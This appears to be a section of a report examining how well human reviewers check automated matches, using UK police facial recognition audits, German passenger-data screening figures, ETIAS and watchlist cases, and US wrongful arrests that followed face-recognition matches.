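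Scottish figures suggest that operators may reject most candidates. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) records 3,813 searches of the same database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, before the change of threshold. They produced 57 leads, or one for every 67 searches. If the software returned candidates in roughly half of those searches, as it did across the UK, operators must have rejected nearly all of them. The two counts may define a match differently, so this is only a rough indication that operators do more than approve what the software returns.

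The chiefs' decision has a reasonable defence. By the cost rule set out earlier, a second look at a photograph takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even when the match is very unlikely to be correct, and a low threshold gives operators more chances to find a rapist or a missing person. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition in London, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that wrong matches take up police resources. A lower threshold gives the operator and the investigator more mistakes to catch, so the defence holds only if these later checks work.

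### What inspectors found

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on those checks in November 2026. Its inspectors had visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April. They considered the searches a valuable tool and had previously urged forces to use them more, but found that forces did not apply the safeguards consistently.

Experienced investigators generally knew that a match needs corroboration. LBC reports that some others did not know that a match is not evidence, and that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately as a result. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request a search, so a disproportionate share of the results goes to the people who understand them least.

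A Home Office survey of 779 Police National Database users, published alongside the inspection, suggests that the problem extends to people with direct access to the database. About a third wrongly thought that a facial recognition match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, although the Home Office had said that specially trained operators carry out the first check.

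Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the survey cannot give a reliable figure for the whole group. If users interested in the subject were more likely to reply, the true level of misunderstanding would be higher than the survey found. A user can also misunderstand the legal status of a match and still compare faces well. The risk arises after the comparison, when an officer treats a match that looks correct as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

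The mistaken belief that a match is evidence differs from the automation bias that experiments measure. An officer who holds it may examine the faces closely and distrust software in general, yet still arrest the wrong person because he does not know that the rules require him to look for anything else. Training could correct that belief fairly easily, but it would do less for an officer who knows the rule and still finds the resemblance so convincing that further enquiries seem pointless.

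Forces also have a duty to check their own searches by auditing 1% of the records. LBC gives the returns that the National Police Chiefs' Council received:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had appointed no auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

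Twelve of the 43 forces audited at least the required number, and two of those audited exactly that number. The other 31 could not show that they had met the requirement, though some of those with missing returns may have carried out audits.

Even if every force complied, auditing a fixed 1% of searches would give small forces too few cases to learn from. According to Biometric Update, several forces made fewer than a thousand search requests in a year, so their audits would cover at most ten. If officers had mishandled one search in fifty, a random sample of ten would have less than a one in five chance of including a mishandled one. At the same error rate, a force with 25,000 requests would examine 250 and almost certainly find several.

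The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but police arrested Choudhury two months later. Many forces do not complete the audits that might produce such reports, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests occurred.

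A single wrongful arrest would also not show that bias contributed to it. The software might have returned the arrested person even at a threshold where all groups had similar false-match rates. Investigators could test this by repeating the search and checking that person's score. If the score fell between the threshold that the chiefs introduced in 2024 and the one they restored, the higher setting would have kept the person off the list. Investigators can run this test only if the force has kept the searched picture and a record of the result.

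The replacement algorithm, from Idemia, may make the issue less pressing. The Home Office says that police can use it at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. LBC reported in November 2026 that it was still under trial. The benefit will also depend on the threshold police choose. They could have reduced the old software's bias by keeping the higher threshold, but they lowered it when leads became scarce.

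### Alerts, stops and arrests in live use

Live facial recognition produces more informative records because each alert points officers to a particular person who is still nearby. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in London raised 2,077 alerts, according to POST. The force counted 2,067 as correct. By that count, about one alert in 208 was wrong, compared with one in 32 in the Western Australian trial.

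The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025. Police arrested none of them and did not stop four. Those four cases are the closest the force's figures come to measuring how often officers override the software. Officers may have checked and rejected those alerts, but they could also have lost sight of someone in a crowd.

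If officers did reject all four alerts, the visual check spared four of the ten wrongly flagged people (40%) a police stop. That would be worse than the 95% in the airport example but better than in Western Australia, where all nine mistakes led to a conversation. With only ten cases, however, the result is statistically compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

The count of wrong alerts also depends partly on the judgement of the officers being examined. If nobody spoke to the four people, somebody must have decided from the pictures that they were not the people on the list. If an officer wrongly rejected a match to a real suspect, the suspect would not be stopped and the correct alert would be recorded as the software's mistake.

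Eight of the ten wrongly flagged people were Black. Even if half the people who passed the cameras had been Black, there would be only about a 5% chance that eight or more of the ten would be. According to the force's annual report, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, independent testing found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses (0.64 since July 2024). The live system uses different software from the national database, so its 0.64 threshold is not comparable with the 0.80 in the laboratory test.

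These two findings can both be correct. The National Physical Laboratory observed that most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the searched picture. If the police put many Black people on a watchlist, Black passers-by have more potential look-alikes on it, so even software that treats each pair of faces fairly will mistakenly flag them more often. Camera placement has a similar effect. A test of the algorithm alone would not detect either cause.

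The 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. Courts had sought 549 of the people arrested and the Metropolitan Police had sought 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than half of the correct alerts therefore did not end in an arrest. An alert can be correct without leading to an arrest because the same person can trigger more than one alert, and police also stop people on the list to check whether they are obeying court conditions.

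The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports that more than three million faces passed the force's cameras in a year and that only 12 alerts were false. These figures show that false alerts remain extremely rare, but they don't show how often the system missed people it should have flagged.

Arrest totals from a pilot in Croydon, south London, are even less informative about accuracy. From October 2025 to March 2026, police mounted the cameras on lampposts and buildings instead of vans. They made 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The force said crime in the area fell 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports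 that offences of violence against women and girls fell 21%, and that 37 of the arrests were for breaching court conditions.

The arrests show that the cameras helped police find people they wanted. The fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras, because crime may have been falling elsewhere too. Checking this would require a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. Neither figure measures how officers treated the alerts.

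A British Transport Police pilot at railway stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The rate of false alerts was close to that of the Metropolitan Police's London operations, but at the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, the station cameras would have raised about 200 correct alerts. As at Holyhead, it is impossible to tell from the counts whether wanted people stayed away or passed unrecognised.

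### The data protection audits

Essex Police had recorded only one false alert in 383,356 scans. The force nevertheless paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Software that raises almost no false alerts can still be biased, for example if it recognises wanted men more reliably than wanted women. That bias would appear only among the wanted people the software failed to recognise.

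The pause came before the regulator audited Essex, so the force identified the problem itself. The regulator's findings were more about management than accuracy. It made 107 recommendations on compliance and good practice across five forces, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator described compliance as inconsistent overall.

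Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better in live than in retrospective use, and that the regulator found gaps in oversight, training, record-keeping and accuracy checks. The difference in compliance is surprising because public debate has focused on live cameras. One possible reason is that live operations are public and have a plan, a watchlist and a commander, whereas one person at a desk can run a retrospective search in a few seconds. British forces now make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year.

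Data protection audits examine whether a force has the policies, records and training that the law requires. A force could meet every requirement and still employ operators who are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, because these audits do not test that skill. Outsiders can also find the results difficult to use. After an earlier audit of South Wales and Gwent police, Computer Weekly noted that the published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but did not specify what the forces had to change.

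In response to that audit, South Wales Police said that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in its area and had produced no false alerts for several years. The regulator had not endorsed either claim in the summary. An audit of compliance with data protection law offers limited assurance about how accurate the technology is on the street.

### Decisions that leave no record

Human review has four possible results, and police record them very unevenly. Confirming the right person helps produce an arrest or a charge, which police forces count carefully. Confirming a stranger is a mistake that may come to light if the person can prove where they were. When an operator rejects a candidate, usually nothing further happens, whether the candidate was a stranger or the offender.

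The most important evidence for the Home Office's claim would therefore be the number of strangers whom operators reject, which the forces are least likely to have. Correctly rejecting a stranger and wrongly rejecting an offender (a false negative) both end without an arrest, so they look the same in the file. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches and makes 50 arrests, all of the right people. Its operators may have rejected 500 strangers and no offenders, or 450 strangers and 50 offenders. To tell these cases apart, the force would need a record of the rejected candidates and some later check on who they were.

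A search that returns nobody is similarly hard to interpret. The offender may never have been arrested, or may be in the database but score below the threshold because the picture was poor. The laboratory's scientists could tell these explanations apart because they knew who was in the collection. Police usually discover that a search missed someone in the database only if they identify the offender by other means and then notice an old custody photograph.

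Biometric Update reports that inspectors found forces often could not tell how effectively they used facial recognition searches or whether the searches had improved their performance. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for tighter limits on the technology, concludes from the same inspection that forces do not record how they use it, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason. That person would also struggle to hold the police accountable, because there would be no record of who made the comparison or on what grounds.

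Police forces could keep better records. The inspectors singled out West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software as an effective way to manage and analyse facial recognition cases. They also recommended that the National Police Chiefs' Council set requirements by the end of 2027 for the information that forces must keep. If those requirements cover only searches that lead to an arrest, the figures on detections will improve, but the quality of human review will remain as uncertain as it is now.

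## Records from passenger screening and watchlists

In 2025, staff at the German authorities that screen air passengers rejected about 59% of the cases that software had flagged. This count covers one country and stops soon after the review, but few security systems in use publish how their flags compare before and after human review. British police seldom record how many suggested face matches their operators reject.

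### From a booking to a police check

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. According to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*, it may include the itinerary, contact details, payment information, seat number and baggage. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), airlines send these files to a national unit, which screens them for links to terrorism and serious crime. Germany's unit is part of the Federal Criminal Police Office.

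The software searches police databases for the passenger's details, to find people and objects already the subject of an alert. It also tests each booking against *patterns*, which are combinations of features that officials associate with a type of crime. An invented example is a one-way ticket bought with cash on the day of departure, on a route that drug couriers use. The Commission promotes the analysis of passenger data especially as a way to identify previously unknown criminals. That depends on the patterns, because the database search can find only people the authorities already know.

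Staff at the German unit examine every match before anyone approaches the passenger. They pass the matches they uphold to the Federal Police or customs, whose officers look for the passenger at the airport and check whether he or she is the person in the alert. Depending on the alert, the officers may then arrest or search the passenger, refuse entry, or note the journey without revealing their interest. Two people therefore review a match before an arrest, the first using only records and the second examining the passenger and passport.

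### What German reviewers discard

Germany's federal government gave the figures in two replies to opposition members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). A case combines all the matches for one passenger on one flight. The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

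| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| All cases | 214,240 | 247,042 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases discarded | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Wanted people found, with identity confirmed | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Of these, people wanted for arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |

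The software raised a case for about one passenger in 717 in 2024 and one in 716 in 2025. Reviewers cut that to roughly one in 1,700 or 1,800. In 2025, they removed nearly 147,000 cases that would otherwise have gone to a police check.

The discard rate is not the software's error rate. Reviewers presumably discard many cases because the passenger is a different person with a similar name, but they may also discard a correct match, for instance because the alert concerns an offence too minor for this kind of screening. The government did not break down the discarded cases by reason or report any check on whether reviewers had let a wanted person through by mistake.

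Lack of time does not obviously explain the reviewers' decisions. The unit had 100 filled posts when the government answered in June 2026. If each person spent 1,600 hours a year only on reviewing cases, they would have about 39 minutes per case. The true figure must be lower because staff also do other work, including handling more than 7,000 requests in 2025 to search stored passenger data. But even a quarter of 39 minutes would exceed the five minutes per alert in the airport example.

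About three-quarters of the cases that reviewers passed on in 2025 (76,204) concerned objects rather than people. Most of these were probably travel documents reported lost or stolen. The government has not evaluated what officers did about them, so the outcome of most upheld cases is unknown.

If the government counted objects and people in the same way, about 24,200 upheld cases remain, and officers found the wanted person in 53% of them, compared with 45% in 2024. These figures understate how often the reviewers were right, because some of the remaining cases came from patterns and had no wanted person to find. The members of parliament who asked the questions also noted that many passengers in the data book a flight but never board it. Officers waiting at the gate for these passengers would not find them, even if the match was correct.

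The results for patterns are much less clear. The government gave one total for upheld cases, without separating those that began with a database match from those that began with a pattern. Because patterns produced so few cases, the discard rate for database matches must lie between 58.6% and 60.5%, but the rate for patterns could be anything from zero to 100%. The list of outcomes covers only people who were already the subject of an alert. The German figures therefore do not show whether patterns find unknown criminals, the benefit that the Commission emphasises.

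The authorities were using 83 patterns in October 2025. The Federal Police had asked for 53, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. One had been running since December 2021, but 66 were less than a year old. Frequent changes might mean that officials promptly replace patterns that fail, or that they have trouble finding ones that work. A count of correct and incorrect flags for each pattern would be needed to tell which.

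The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020), as summarised by Wahl in the criminal law journal eucrim, argues that the system was identifying high-risk travellers without impinging on honest ones. Its evidence is that national units had transferred only a small fraction of passengers' data to law enforcement. But that fraction is calculated from everyone screened, like the error rate in the Australian face recognition trial, so it would be tiny whether the referrals were nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

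### Why names match so often

Names are poor identifiers, and bookings often contain little else to tell two people apart. One Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Airlines' systems may drop accents or run two names together, and customers make typing errors. Software that required an exact match would miss wanted people because of small differences in spelling, so designers allow near matches, but each additional spelling also matches more unrelated people.

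A date of birth rules out most false matches on a name. Suppose 1,000 passengers a year share a wanted man's name, and their birthdays are spread evenly over 40 years. A search by name alone flags all 1,000. If the alert also gives his year of birth, about 25 remain, and with the full date the chance that any remain is about 7%. If either the alert or the booking lacks the date, a reviewer has to look for something else, such as an address or a passport number.

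A larger database produces more false matches of names, just as it does of faces. If the German databases held a million entries (an invented figure), checking 176.9 million passengers against every entry would take about 177 trillion comparisons. Even if every case discarded in 2025 was a false match, the software would have made a mistake only about once in 1.2 billion comparisons.

New EU rules may improve the data. They will require airlines to send details collected at boarding through a central EU router in real time. According to the members of parliament, governments are also meant to use these details to validate the bookings. Passport data should let software rule out many false matches before a person has to review them, and would show who had boarded. The German government reported that the router was still under development in June 2026.

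### Rules about travellers nobody is looking for

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend automated screening to people who can visit Europe without a visa, who will apply online before they travel. The software will first search EU, Europol and Interpol databases and the ETIAS watchlist. It will then apply *screening rules*. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, a European Union publication, defines these as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The rules compare an application with indicators of a security risk, illegal immigration or a high epidemic risk. The indicators combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

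If nothing matches, the system will normally issue an authorisation within minutes, and no official will see the application. If there is a match, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, a central unit first checks whether the applicant's data correspond to the data that triggered it, and if they do, officials in one of the member states decide on the application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires them to assess each person individually when the match comes from a screening rule. They may ask for more information or hold an interview.

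The central unit's check works better for database matches than for screening rules. When software confuses an applicant with a wanted man of the same name, a careful official can discover the mistake. But if a rule flags unemployed men in their twenties from a particular city, comparing such an applicant's form with the rule will only confirm that he fits it, and he may still be harmless. The national officials have to decide whether he poses a risk, and the form contains little relevant information beyond the features that caused the flag. Their review will add most when they obtain new information, for example by interviewing him.

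Applicants also supply their own data. A person who suspects that the rules penalise unemployment can claim to have a job, and if the claim prevents a match, nobody will check it.

ETIAS has not yet screened any real travellers. The EU planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026, but in August Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported another postponement. The Commission told the consumer organisation Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place" (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). By the autumn, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had announced a 2027 launch in a letter to member states, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*. In November there was still no official date, although Poland expected the system to start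 between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*.

Which? reports that most applicants should get an answer within minutes, but that a request for more information could take up to 14 days and an interview up to 30. Someone could therefore miss a trip because of a false match, even if staff later correct it.

### A wrong entry, correctly matched

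In November 2004 an FBI agent in California filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked him to tick the watchlists on which she should not appear. He misread it, ticked the boxes the wrong way round and unintentionally put her on the no-fly list, the part of the US terrorist watchlist that bars people from boarding aircraft.

When she tried to fly from San Francisco in January 2005, police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She flew to Malaysia the next day, but the US government then revoked her visa, and she could not return to Stanford. She sued, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered the government to trace and correct the records based on the mistake.

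The software in this case correctly matched a passenger to her entry on a list, and an officer who checked her passport would have confirmed the match. The error was human, and the software spread it quickly to agencies whose staff had no access to the agent's reasons and no cause to doubt them. Reviewers of passenger data appear mostly to check identities, which protects people who resemble someone on a list but does not help those who should not be on it.

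The German count has the same limitation. Officers confirmed the identity of 12,819 people in 2025, but the count does not show whether the alert against each of them was justified or up to date. Someone has to check the evidence behind an entry to discover a mistake like the one about Ibrahim.

In 2009 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had left people on the terrorist watchlist after closing their cases, and had failed to nominate others it was investigating for terrorism. The list therefore had both kinds of error before any software compared passengers with it, and changing the matching threshold would not have corrected either one.

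Travellers can also challenge screening results. Since 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security has run a redress programme where people who have had repeated trouble at airports can get a number to enter when they book. The number helps the software distinguish them from someone on the list with a similar name. This is a sensible remedy for people with similar names, who would otherwise have to prove on every journey that they are not the person listed.

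The redress procedure is a much weaker remedy for someone whose own watchlist entry is wrong. Ibrahim used an earlier version in 2005, and about a year later received a letter that did not say whether she was or had ever been on a list. A person who does not know that an entry exists, or what it rests on, can hardly supply the facts to refute it. The government did not confirm entries because it feared that doing so would alert real terrorists. After a federal court in Oregon found the procedure inadequate in 2014, the government began to tell US citizens and permanent residents whom it had stopped from flying whether they were on the no-fly list. Ibrahim would not have qualified because she was a foreign student.

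### The bomber who was not on the list

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam. The explosive hidden in his underwear caught fire but failed to detonate, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

His father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria in November to warn officials about his son's extremism. The warning led to an entry in a large intelligence database, but nobody added the son's name to the watchlist used to screen airline passengers. The software therefore produced no alert for officers to review.

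In January 2010 the White House published a summary of its review, which found that US agencies had had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot. Besides the father's warning, they had intelligence about an attack that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing, but the fragments were scattered among a great deal of other material and analysts did not connect them. The State Department also misspelt the son's name when it searched for a visa after the father's visit, and initially believed that he did not have a valid one.

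That search failed because it was too strict, the opposite of the problem that fills the German reviewers' queue. A more tolerant search might have found the visa, but it would also have returned more strangers with similar names. The larger failure came earlier, when officials decided whether a worrying report was enough to put someone on the watchlist. After the attack, the US government lowered the threshold of evidence for that decision. This increased the risk of adding innocent people, whom an identity check at the airport would not protect.

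### Arrests without a count of threats

The German government can say how many people its officers arrested but not how many of them were dangerous, because it has no more detailed statistics on the alerts. The 1,556 people wanted for arrest in 2025 are not broken down by offence, so the figures don't show how many, if any, were terrorists.

It is also unclear how many of the arrests depended on screening passenger data. A wanted person who arrives from outside Europe's passport-free area also has to show a passport to an officer, who might have found the same alert. The screening probably matters more on flights within the EU, where most passengers meet no border control. Such flights accounted for 616 of the 1,525 arrests in 2024, according to the German government. When asked for the 2025 figure, the government replied that it does not record the number. By then it was screening every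 incoming route from other EU countries, despite a 2022 EU court ruling that restricted the practice.

Other countries have offered even less. *European Commission finds shortcomings in the implementation of the Passenger Name Record* (2020) objects that the Commission based its favourable review on "tangible results" that governments had reported and outsiders could not verify. The few successful arrests a government describes may well be real, but readers cannot weigh them against the burden on other passengers without the number of flags and the number of searches that found nothing.

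Reporter.gr's *Φον ντερ Λάιεν* reports, citing a letter from von der Leyen, that Europe's new border register, the Entry/Exit System, had logged over 204 million entries and exits, more than 69,000 refusals of entry and over 1,750 people whom the authorities judged a threat to internal security. That is about nine people for every million crossings, close to the ten per million travellers in the airport example. Because the figure is based on officials' judgements, it may include some people who were harmless, and it omits any dangerous traveller whom nobody recognised.

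Agencies could find some of their misses without waiting for an attack if they routinely compared discarded matches with later detentions at passport control. If reviewers discard a match and an officer later detains the same passenger on the same alert, the reviewers probably made a mistake. This comparison would not cover travellers who never enter the system. German law, for example, exempts private flights from passenger-data screening, and the government told parliament that it had no information on how many people arrive on them.

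## Wrongful arrests and missed threats

Lawsuits over individual arrests often show what a reviewer looked at before agreeing with the software, because lawyers can obtain the emails, photographs and warrant applications. Police and border statistics seldom include this information. The lawsuits show how particular reviews failed but not how often reviews fail, because nobody sues over a false match that an officer rejected, and some people may never learn that software led the police to them.

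The best-documented cases come from the United States. An officer there who wants an arrest warrant swears to the facts in writing, and a judge decides whether they amount to *probable cause* (reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime). A false match therefore usually leads to jail only if both the officer and the judge fail to catch it.

### A suspect 300 miles away

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who is from Fort Myers. He is suing them with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. The fullest account of the investigation is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only Dillon's side but quotes the police notes and the warrant application.

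An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the investigator sent these pictures to other police agencies, although he had the video itself. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through facial recognition software and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the lawyers, the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the software had returned or how they had scored.

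The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that the match was correct. The ACLU says the search used Florida's statewide system, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs. Even at a false-match rate of one in a million, searching that many images would return about 38 false matches on average.

The investigator telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls that the officer replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The police never showed the girl any photographs.

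There was also evidence against the match. A search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side. This was weak evidence, because he could have travelled another way. Much stronger evidence came from the manager, who had also given the police their best evidence for the match. She had earlier called the suspect a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times, and Dillon was very unlikely to be one because he lived more than 300 miles away.

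According to the ACLU, the warrant application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice but left out the number-plate search, the words "regular customer", the distance to Dillon's home, his denial and his scar. A judge signed the warrant the day after the investigator applied. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

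A sergeant, an investigator, a witness and a judge all considered the match, but only the investigator had all the evidence. His behaviour resembles strong automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because he obtained the contrary evidence and went ahead anyway. Dillon's lawyers make the more serious allegation that he knowingly or recklessly withheld that evidence from the judge. If so, the judge's approval provided no additional safeguard, however carefully the judge read the application.

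### How doubts disappear between agencies

Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an article for the ACLU, that Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail because of a facial recognition search that someone outside the police may have run. A woman had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the woman's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

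The bank investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. A detective there seemed to have two reasons to suspect her, but both came from the same search.

Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not investigate another name on a fraudulent cheque. Guards at a military base found the warrants in June 2021, when she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. She lost her job. When the last charges were dropped in December, she was released in Maryland without a phone or money.

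Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, was in custody for nearly as long. Someone had used a fake military identity card to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through facial recognition software. Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* reports that the software returned a picture of Lipps from social media. West Fargo police passed the lead to a detective in Fargo, who obtained a warrant. Federal marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting.

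Prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had lost her home and car. The false match may not explain all of her time in jail. SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* reports that Tennessee held her for the first 108 days over alleged probation violations in older, unrelated cases.

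The photograph on a forged card may not show the person who used it. Even from a perfect face comparison, the police would have learned only whose photograph was on the card. They would still have needed evidence that this person had gone to the banks.

Fargo denies that its detective treated the result as a positive identification or stopped investigating once he had it. The city accepts that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. It also stresses that other agencies ran the searches. That may help its legal defence, but its own detective still had to judge the lead, and the force had not trained him to do so.

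Misidentification can also happen when the pictures are good. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the cameras recorded his face unobstructed. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the court ruling in the Argentine legal journal Diario Judicial, reports that the software linked him both to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile in a different name. The detective decided that both were Osorio. The images in the court file show two Black men with facial hair but different features, hairstyles, complexions and head shapes.

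In the sworn document that led to the warrant, the detective wrote that he had found the mugshot "using investigative tools" (in translation), without mentioning facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for 15 days before he got bail. A grand jury then indicted him, and prosecutors dropped the case only after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska.

In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to continue. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling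 came before either side had presented evidence at trial.

In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, detectives applied for a search warrant without disclosing that facial recognition had helped them identify their suspect, or that the software had also returned pictures of other people. The judge who approved the search therefore had no chance to ask how likely it was that the software had picked the wrong man. Another judge later excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The ruling does not mean that the match was wrong.

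### Witnesses who confirm the software's choice

In a photo lineup, police place a suspect's picture among "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. The fillers should resemble the suspect. The test is fair if police suspect him for a reason other than his appearance, such as fingerprints or a tip, because an innocent suspect should then look no more like the culprit than the fillers do.

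Facial recognition undermines the lineup test by choosing a suspect because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, and most of them will look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks whoever looks most like the culprit will tend to pick the suspect, whether or not he is guilty.

An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 5% of the time. The witness is then 12 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, that ratio falls to 1.5. In the earlier example of a search through 19 million photographs, a match had about a 4.5% chance of being right. A pick from the first lineup would raise that to about 36%, and a pick from the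 second to only about 7%.

Yu and Wessler attribute the wrongful arrests of at least seven people to lineups of this kind. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional facial examiners comparing unfamiliar faces in simulated searches. Detectives may have a different error rate, but this figure gives little reason to treat a detective's comparison of two photographs as strong confirmation.

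Other evidence could have cleared some of the people whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

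A lineup can also protect the police in court. In February 2023, Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her photograph from a lineup that followed a face search. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Detroit had already settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, who was also wrongly arrested, and no longer allows arrests based only on lineups that follow a face search.

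The Eurasia Review article proposes a useful test, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Dillon's case, this would also remove the manager's choice of his photograph, because she saw it only as a result of the search. In Kimberlee Williams's case, all three counties would lose their reason for suspecting her.

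### Faulty software or faulty policing

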